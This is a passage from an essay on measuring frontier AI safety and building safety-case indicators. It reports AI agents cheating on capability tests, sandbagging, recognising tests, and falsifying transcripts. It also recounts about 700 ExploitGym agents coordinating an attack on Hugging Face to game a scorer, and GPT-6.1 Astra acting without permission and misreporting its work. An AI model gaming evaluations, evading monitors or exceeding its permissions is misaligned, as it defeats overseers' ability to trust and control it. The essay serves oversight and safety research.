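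Gaming usually makes a system look safer, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made it look more capable, and therefore more dangerous when judged against a safety threshold. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging as a subject for research, not yet as a risk with mature tests. A capability score may therefore overstate or understate what a model can do.

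METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so open. If OpenAI's staff could detect cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, they would probably also have noticed something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. By the same reasoning, fewer recorded violations in a later model would be harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the developer had fixed the problem or that the model had learned to avoid the monitors. METR argues that an ordinary pre-release test can't settle which is true, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

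### An attack aimed at the scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by a wish to steal the answers. Agents with impossible tasks had no honest way to pass, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. Many tried to make an attempt look legitimate because they expected the scorer to check how they had reached the answer.

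As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check, so the benchmark could have recorded successes on tasks that nobody can solve. The agents also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. This matters beyond this benchmark because evaluators turn to the transcripts when they doubt a score. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.

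The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their datasets also missed a small part of the activity. Their conclusion about motive is cautious, but it fits what the agents under investigation spent most of their time on before the attack.

There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted a better ExploitGym score at another company's expense. Removing staff incentives, which helps with injury rates, would have done nothing here because the pressure came from giving agents a goal and a score.

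The impossible tasks were useful by accident, because their true pass rate is zero and any pass reveals a fault in the scoring or an agent that has cheated. Evaluators could include a few such tasks on purpose, much as a monitoring team plants violations. They would have to contain the agents well, because the impossible tasks seem to have prompted the search for a way around the scorer.

### Making the results more trustworthy

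One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work, for example by building them from tasks people have given the model, so that it has fewer clues that it is being tested. Realistic tests are harder to build for the most serious risks, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

Developers can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as a drilling company can compare its drills with real kicks. OpenAI now monitors most of its deployments, so it could check whether its monitors flag misbehaviour as often in real work as in tests of similar tasks. If the rate in real work were several times higher, the tests would be too artificial or too easy. If the rates were similar, both figures would be more credible, though a model that hid its misbehaviour from the monitors in both settings would also produce similar rates.

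Checks of a model's internal state don't rely on what the model writes, so in principle they could detect that it has recognised a test even when its reasoning never mentions one. OpenAI uses classifiers that read the network's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Anthropic includes evidence from inside the model in all its recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

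These checks also need testing. A classifier learns from examples, and the available examples may come from models trained to misbehave in a particular way, so the classifier could work well on those models and miss other kinds of problems. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing", and recommends that developers of the most advanced systems treat much of their key evidence as possibly suspect.

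Outside evaluators can help, but at present they work under terms set by the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions or tone, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

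Wijk and colleagues also disclose that OpenAI could redact private information from their report on the Hugging Face investigation, though they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive claims. An evaluator who has to ask for access faces this problem even if the developer never applies any pressure.

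Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that Anthropic judges able to automate AI research and contains redactions serious enough to stop outsiders from assessing the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers. Beyond these requirements, Anthropic has committed to embed independent evaluators inside the company and to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including how to pay for them and protect their independence.

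METR also wants independent investigations after incidents. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, a long time for a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

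Developers can act on test results even though current tests have weaknesses. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The new model was less honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes these details from a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. If the model recognised some of the tests and behaved better in them, its behaviour in ordinary use would have been worse than the results suggested. The comparison with the previous model was bad enough for OpenAI to decide without knowing the exact rate of misbehaviour.

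## Choosing indicators for a frontier AI safety case

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing the test results. But a developer writing a safety case has to say in advance which results would count against its claims and what it will do if they appear.

### From a claim to a threshold

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) builds an indicator from a metric, a threshold and an exposure, and links it to a claim, an assumption or a barrier in the safety case. Its example is an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position, and the main danger is that it runs off the side. If the safety case allows one such overrun per million taxi operations, the metric is the number of overruns, the threshold is one, and the exposure is a million operations.

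*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) also recommends recording the assumption behind each indicator, how and when to check that assumption, and what to do if it proves false. The table combines the two approaches. The aircraft threshold comes from Denney and Pai, but the actions and the AI column are illustrative.

| Part | Self-taxiing aircraft | AI agents |
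|---|---|---|
| Claim | The aircraft rarely runs off the runway | Agents rarely take serious unauthorised actions |
| Assumption | The neural network disengages when the aircraft strays | Staff notice and report such actions |
| Measure | Failures to disengage | Share of staged incidents that staff report |
| Threshold | At most 2 in 10 operations | A minimum share, set in advance |
| Action | Return to the original operating limits | Restrict what the agents can access |

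Staying within a limit doesn't prove the safety claim. If the target is one overrun per million operations, an aircraft with three times that rate would still have a 20 percent chance of one overrun or none in the next million. An aircraft that exactly met the target would have a 26 percent chance of two or more, which would break the limit. A limit on rare events is therefore more useful for warning of a problem than for proving that a system is safe.

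Because overruns are rare, Denney and Pai also measure the barriers that prevent them. In their example, the neural network disengages when it should in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75 percent. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the network disengages, so that the runway can handle more traffic. In four of the next ten operations, the network fails to disengage when it should have under the original rule. The pooled success rate is (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10), or 71 percent.

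When Denney and Pai put this figure into their risk model, along with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, the probability of an overrun rises by about half. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability reaches about 15 times its original value, although no aircraft has left the runway. They call this gradual loss of safety margins practical drift, and stress that it can come from ordinary trade-offs between safety and performance, without anyone trying to undermine safety.

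However, ten operations are too few to show drift reliably. A network that still disengaged 75 percent of the time would have a 22 percent chance of failing four or more times in ten, and it would exceed the limit of two failures almost half the time. A developer choosing a threshold should calculate how often a healthy system would cross it. AI developers can often run hundreds of tests, so a noisy threshold is harder to justify for them than for an airline.

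Denney and Pai would keep the original definition of a failure even after the operator relaxes the rule. Leveson describes what can happen otherwise. At Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, someone turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, most likely to save money. The plant then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, and so lost its early warning before the disastrous release of 1984. An AI developer could similarly lower its count of "unauthorised" actions by giving its agents wider permissions, even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

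Safety engineers call a safety case dynamic when a system's operators use such measurements to revise the argument during the system's life. Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed this in 2015. UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, applies the same principle by tying safety performance indicators to the claims in a vehicle's safety case.

A safety case for frontier AI needs frequent revision because the system changes so quickly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case that allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, plus a limited amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the case expires and the developer has to prepare a new one, even if nobody has reported an incident.

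### Which indicators to choose

A developer could measure hundreds of things. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle before it lost *Columbia* in 2003, but according to Leveson none of them helped predict the loss. The main proposals for choosing indicators differ in where they start.

HSE's guide starts from the controls and gives each important one a leading and a lagging indicator. The pair is most useful when the two disagree. HSE's explanations for a disagreement assume honest reporting, but gaming or under-reporting could also cause one.

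| Leading indicator | Lagging indicator | HSE's explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | The leading indicator measures something too far from the control | Staff aren't reporting failures |
| Good | Poor | The control doesn't work | Staff are rushing the activity to meet a target |
| Good | Good | The control works as intended | Both numbers are misleading |

A surprise test, such as planting violations for the monitors to find, could help distinguish these explanations. An activity measure paired with an incident count is therefore weaker than a pair that includes such a test.

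Hopkins starts from the harm and works back through its causes only until he finds events frequent enough to count. For AI agents, the chain might run from a catastrophe to a serious break-in, then to an attempted break-in that a control blocked. A developer with 100 blocked attempts a month could stop there. The measure would then stay close to the harm, and the developer wouldn't be counting training courses when better evidence exists. But blocked attempts could rise because the agents are behaving worse or because the monitors are catching more, so the developer still needs to know the detection rate.

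Leveson starts from the assumptions that make people think a system is safe. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. Their safety depended partly on having two controllers on duty, and on pilots obeying the onboard collision-avoidance system if it contradicted the controller. For some time, the control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night. One of the airlines had also long failed to train its pilots to follow the onboard system over the controller, and apparently nobody was checking that training. Checks on staffing and training could have exposed both problems before the collision.

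She asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime instead of estimating how likely that is, because such estimates have a poor record. Boeing estimated that a problem with the 787's lithium-ion batteries would occur once in 10 million flight hours. It occurred twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimated rate.

For an AI developer, the list might include the assumptions that monitors see every session with tools and that agents can't alter their own transcripts. The ExploitGym agents broke the second assumption. Almost any assumption about a new technology could fail, so the list may become unmanageable. To limit the work, Leveson would rank the assumptions by the severity of the harm if they failed, and check many of them only occasionally. When she and her colleagues analysed a new safety authority at NASA, they listed 250 risks, most of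 which didn't need continual assessment.

The evidence that her approach prevents accidents is thin. Researchers using a related method at a drinking-water plant found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and managers adopted 14. The managers evidently found those 14 useful, but that doesn't show that the signs predict accidents. Still, an assumption check has an advantage against gaming, because the checker looks for a specific condition that would undermine the argument and doesn't need a good overall score.

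*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, starts from the amount of risk that society will accept and turns it into thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through a test of what the model can do. A key control indicator measures how well safeguards work, for example by a model's score on a jailbreak benchmark or the number of successful jailbreaks per month. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a corresponding threshold, or the developer must pause development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends the same two kinds of indicator.

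Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, triggers a requirement for a particular level of security. The requirement is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. They acknowledge that current methods can't easily connect a test score to a risk so precisely.

Their rule rightly requires safeguards to improve as models become more dangerous, but it also gives developers a reason to keep the capability score low. If weak elicitation turns a true score of 65 percent into 55, the requirement for stronger security never applies. Campos and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and want developers to estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities, to try as hard as a real attacker would, and to let independent third parties vet the tests and run their own.

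A developer can combine these approaches, using Leveson's list to identify what could undermine the safety case, Hopkins's rule to find events it can count, HSE's pairing to reveal discrepancies between measures, and SaferAI's thresholds to tell when a more capable model needs stronger controls. None of them lets the developer calculate how many incidents it is missing.

### What frontier AI safety cases lack

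A safety case needs a sound argument as well as good indicators. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with those in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and finds that the AI cases concentrate too much on deployment. The developer tests a finished model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe to release. Aircraft engine makers also run tests, such as firing birds into an engine, but their argument also rests on design decisions made throughout development.

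Feakins and colleagues want evidence from the whole life of the system, including decisions about training data and what happens after release. They also find gaps in how AI developers identify hazards. For example, it is unclear whether a model learning the wrong goal counts as a hazard straight away or only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. If developers set a high threshold for harm, they would not count most of the smaller failures that could serve as warnings.

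AI developers lack industry standards from which to derive specific safety requirements, so they largely choose their own thresholds. A carmaker, by contrast, can take required integrity levels from an international standard. Someone also has to accept responsibility for the risk that remains after all the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues give the example of OpenAI and Apollo Research's work on scheming, which reduced the measured rate from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The developer may accept the rest as residual risk, but if the model recognised some of the tests, the rate being accepted may be higher than 1 percent.

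Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that frontier AI safety cases tend to examine a model's abilities separately from the setting where people will use it. An agent with no internet access and one that can log in to a hospital's systems may run on the same model, but the same rate of unauthorised actions would be far more serious in the hospital. Buhl and colleagues allow the setting to be very broad, such as access for anyone with an online account, provided the developer states it in the safety case. The developer could then set separate thresholds for the riskiest uses instead of relying on one average.

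Safety cases themselves may not work. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible, without robust evidence that they are effective. A review after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise. Indicators with thresholds offer some protection because later results can contradict the document, but they won't help much if the developer can quietly change the thresholds.

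### Fewer than five in a million

Suppose a developer claims that its agents take fewer than 5 serious unauthorised actions per million sessions. It defines "serious" as entering a system or changing data without permission. After a million sessions, staff have reported none. The 3/n rule gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3 per million, so the claim seems to hold.

This depends on the assumption that staff would have reported any serious action. The developer can't check this by counting real incidents, because it doesn't know about the ones it missed. So an independent team stages 50 incidents and mixes them into the ordinary work of the monitoring staff, who report 20. The estimated detection rate is 40 percent, and the bound becomes

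upper bound = 3 ÷ detection rate = 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 per million

The detection rate is uncertain because it comes from only 50 attempts. Its 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 28 to 54 percent. At 28 percent, the bound on serious actions is about 11 per million, so the developer no longer has good evidence that serious actions occur at a rate below 5 per million.

| Staged incidents reported | Detection rate | Low end of interval | Upper bound at detection rate | Upper bound at low end |
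|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 37 of 50 | 74% | 60% | 4.1 | 4.96 |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The developer could therefore require staff to report at least 37 of every 50 staged incidents. This standard is strict because it combines an upper bound on incidents with a pessimistic estimate of detection. A less cautious developer might use the detection rate itself instead of the pessimistic estimate, but reporting 20 out of 50 would still fall short.

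Failing to meet the threshold doesn't show that the agents are dangerous, since they may have taken no serious unauthorised actions. The developer could improve its monitoring and repeat the exercise, or collect more sessions. It would need more than 1.5 million clean sessions at a detection rate of 40 percent, and about 2.2 million if the detection rate is at the low end. It could also claim a rate below 12 per million instead of 5, but then it would have to argue that 12 is safe enough. Meanwhile it could restrict the agents' access, since its argument for giving them that access no longer holds.

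One real report would change the result considerably. With perfect detection, a single serious action in a million sessions gives an upper bound of 4.7 per million, which only just supports the claim. At the low end of the detection estimate, the bound is about 17 per million, which does not support it. The developer should also investigate the incident, whatever the rate.

The calculation treats sessions as independent, but agents can act together, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose the million sessions consist of 1,000 groups of 1,000 agents that share messages. If the agents in each group tend to misbehave together, the developer has observed only 1,000 independent trials. Even with perfect detection, the 3/n rule would allow up to 3 bad groups in 1,000, or 3,000 bad sessions per million. The developer would need to calculate the rate by group or prevent the agents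 from communicating.

### Making staged incidents realistic

The correction is only as good as the resemblance between staged and real incidents. Suppose half of the 50 staged incidents are obvious, such as an agent downloading a password file, and half are subtle, such as an agent using a permission that it should have given up. Staff report 18 of the 25 obvious ones and 2 of the 25 subtle ones, which gives the same total of 20. If 90 percent of real incidents are subtle, the detection rate for real incidents is

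0.1 × 72% + 0.9 × 8% = 14.4%

and the upper bound rises to about 21 per million. The developer should therefore report detection separately for each kind of incident. It can base the mixture on past incidents, though these are probably the ones that were easiest to notice. Red-teamers who haven't seen the monitoring system could add subtler examples.

Staff must also not recognise the incidents as staged. If 10 of the 20 reports came from people who recognised an exercise, those cases are weak evidence of how vigilant staff normally are. Removing them leaves 10 reports from 40 incidents, a detection rate of 25 percent and a bound of 12. The developer could ask staff afterwards which cases they suspected, although some may not admit it.

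Planting a prepared transcript keeps the agent being assessed from recognising the test, because that agent doesn't take part. But if another AI model is the monitor, it may detect that the transcript is artificial. A more realistic exercise would have a red-team agent break into a copy of a real system. This takes more work, and the team has to make sure the agent can't get out of the copy.

A staged incident also tests only internal reporting, because the team running the exercise will normally stop it before anyone sends a false report to a regulator. If the company discloses only half of the serious incidents its staff report, a public count would need a further correction, which the exercise can't provide.

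Staff could also game the detection rate by reporting almost everything. A monitor that flags all 50 staged incidents has a perfect detection rate, but if it also flags 1 percent of ordinary sessions, people have to review 10,000 false alarms per million sessions and may start closing cases without reading them. The developer should count a staged incident as detected only when a person has correctly identified it as serious, and should publish the number of false alarms alongside the detection rate.

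### A candidate mix of indicators

These examples suggest a different use for each type of measure. Activity measures would be preconditions, surprise tests would provide the main evidence, and incident counts, corrected for how many incidents go undetected, would be used to check whether the test results match real use.

| Type of measure | Example for AI agents | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
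| A: activity | Share of tool-using sessions monitored | Allows the developer to use the other evidence | Suspends the claim |
| B: surprise test | Share of staged incidents reported | Supports the claim that monitoring works | Removes support for a low incident rate |
| C: failure in use | Serious unauthorised actions, corrected for detection | Supports the claim about the rate | Can refute the claim |

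Activity measures can undermine a safety case's main claim, but they can't establish it because, as Buhl and colleagues put it, a safety case must "ultimately be about outcomes". If the developer monitored only half of the sessions, a clean record would provide no direct evidence about the other half. Using activity measures only to challenge the claim also reduces the reward for gaming them, since raising coverage from 99 to 100 percent would gain the developer almost nothing. A developer near the minimum coverage could still manipulate its session total, so an outsider should check which sessions that total includes.

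This mix may rely too heavily on tests, since models are getting better at recognising them. This is a serious concern for tests of the model's behaviour, but less so for tests of monitoring that use planted transcripts, because the agent has no chance to adjust its behaviour. The corrected incident count also provides some protection because it comes from real use.

Small developers may have too few sessions to support a claim of a very low incident rate. A company with 10,000 sessions and no incidents has an upper bound of 300 incidents per million sessions, even with perfect detection. It could prove that its monitors work well by staging as many incidents as a large company, but its own record still couldn't support a claim of fewer than 5 per million. It would have to make a weaker claim, pool data with companies that use the same model in similar ways, or rely on controls that prevent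 the action altogether.

The mix could also create false confidence by producing a single precise number. The figure of 7.5 depends on the definition of "serious" and the choice of staged incidents, and another team could reasonably get 5 or 20. The developer should settle both choices before collecting the data and also publish the results under other plausible assumptions. If a new model or a wider set of permissions makes the old sessions unrepresentative, the exposure count should restart from zero.

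### Who collects the data, and who gets paid

HSE advises that the management team should set the tolerance for an indicator, rather than the person responsible for the activity. This stops a maintenance supervisor from deciding how much overdue maintenance is acceptable. This separation isn't enough at an AI developer, because senior managers may want to release the model on time and so tolerate too much risk. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the acceptable risk, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft by allowing fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators do this for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own limit and consult the public about it.

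They also separate the managers who make risk decisions from the people who advise on and check those decisions. An internal audit team would report to a committee of the board, and outside specialists would provide expertise the auditors lack. In the worked example, the audit team could choose the dates and types of the staged incidents, while an outside evaluator kept the list of what it had planted. The monitoring staff would know that exercises happen, but not when. Nobody on the release team should be able to delete a case or reclassify it after seeing the result.

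Leveson would also write the action plan before anyone finds a broken assumption, because people under pressure find reasons to dismiss bad news. If staff report only 20 of 50 staged incidents, the plan might require the developer to remove the agents' internet access within a day and give the monitoring team a month to improve. Without a plan already in place, the developer would have to decide how serious the result was while customers were waiting for the product.

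No one's pay should depend on the incident count, but it matters more that someone independent of the company collects the data. Contractors at Network Rail hid injuries largely because they feared losing work, and a safety case creates similar pressure even without bonuses. If too many incidents would stop a company from deploying a valuable model, that gives it a stronger incentive to underreport than almost any individual reward would.

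Rewarding staff for catching staged incidents is less risky, since the developer knows how many were planted and nobody can raise the score by hiding a real incident. Staff could still raise it by learning the schedule or flagging everything. A modest team reward that also took false alarms into account might be reasonable, but there seems little reason to try it before the developer knows whether professional pride is enough.

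### Risks with nothing to count

This method works for unauthorised actions because they can happen without disaster and someone can stage them. It works much less well for a catastrophe that might come without smaller events first. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a possible safety objective: a probability below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To support that figure from a clean record alone, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event. Staged incidents can't shorten this, because they measure whether people would notice an event, not how often one would occur.

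For these risks the developer has to argue from the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards. It might use the most demanding tests it can run to argue that the model can't give useful help with a biological weapon. If the model crosses the capability threshold, that argument fails and the developer needs evidence that its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Campos and colleagues consider even this insufficient beyond a certain level of danger. The developer would then need positive evidence that the model won't cause harm, and as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that gives strong assurance of that.

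Leveson's assumption checks are probably the most useful indicators, because they don't require a catastrophe or a known ratio of small events to large ones. The developer could check whether outsiders had found a new way to extract dangerous information, or whether a new tool had made a model more capable than it was in testing. If either had happened, the developer would reopen the safety case immediately. But the checks cover only assumptions that someone has written down, so passing them all can't establish the probability of catastrophe.

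Someone still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that the usual way of combining a harm's probability with its severity is problematic when the possible harm is the end of humanity, because the severity then appears infinite however small the probability. They think the British legal requirement that a risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" eases this problem. It lets an operator stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer that can't support its claim about such a risk should say so in the safety case, name the person who proposes to accept the risk, and let a regulator or another independent body decide whether to allow deployment.
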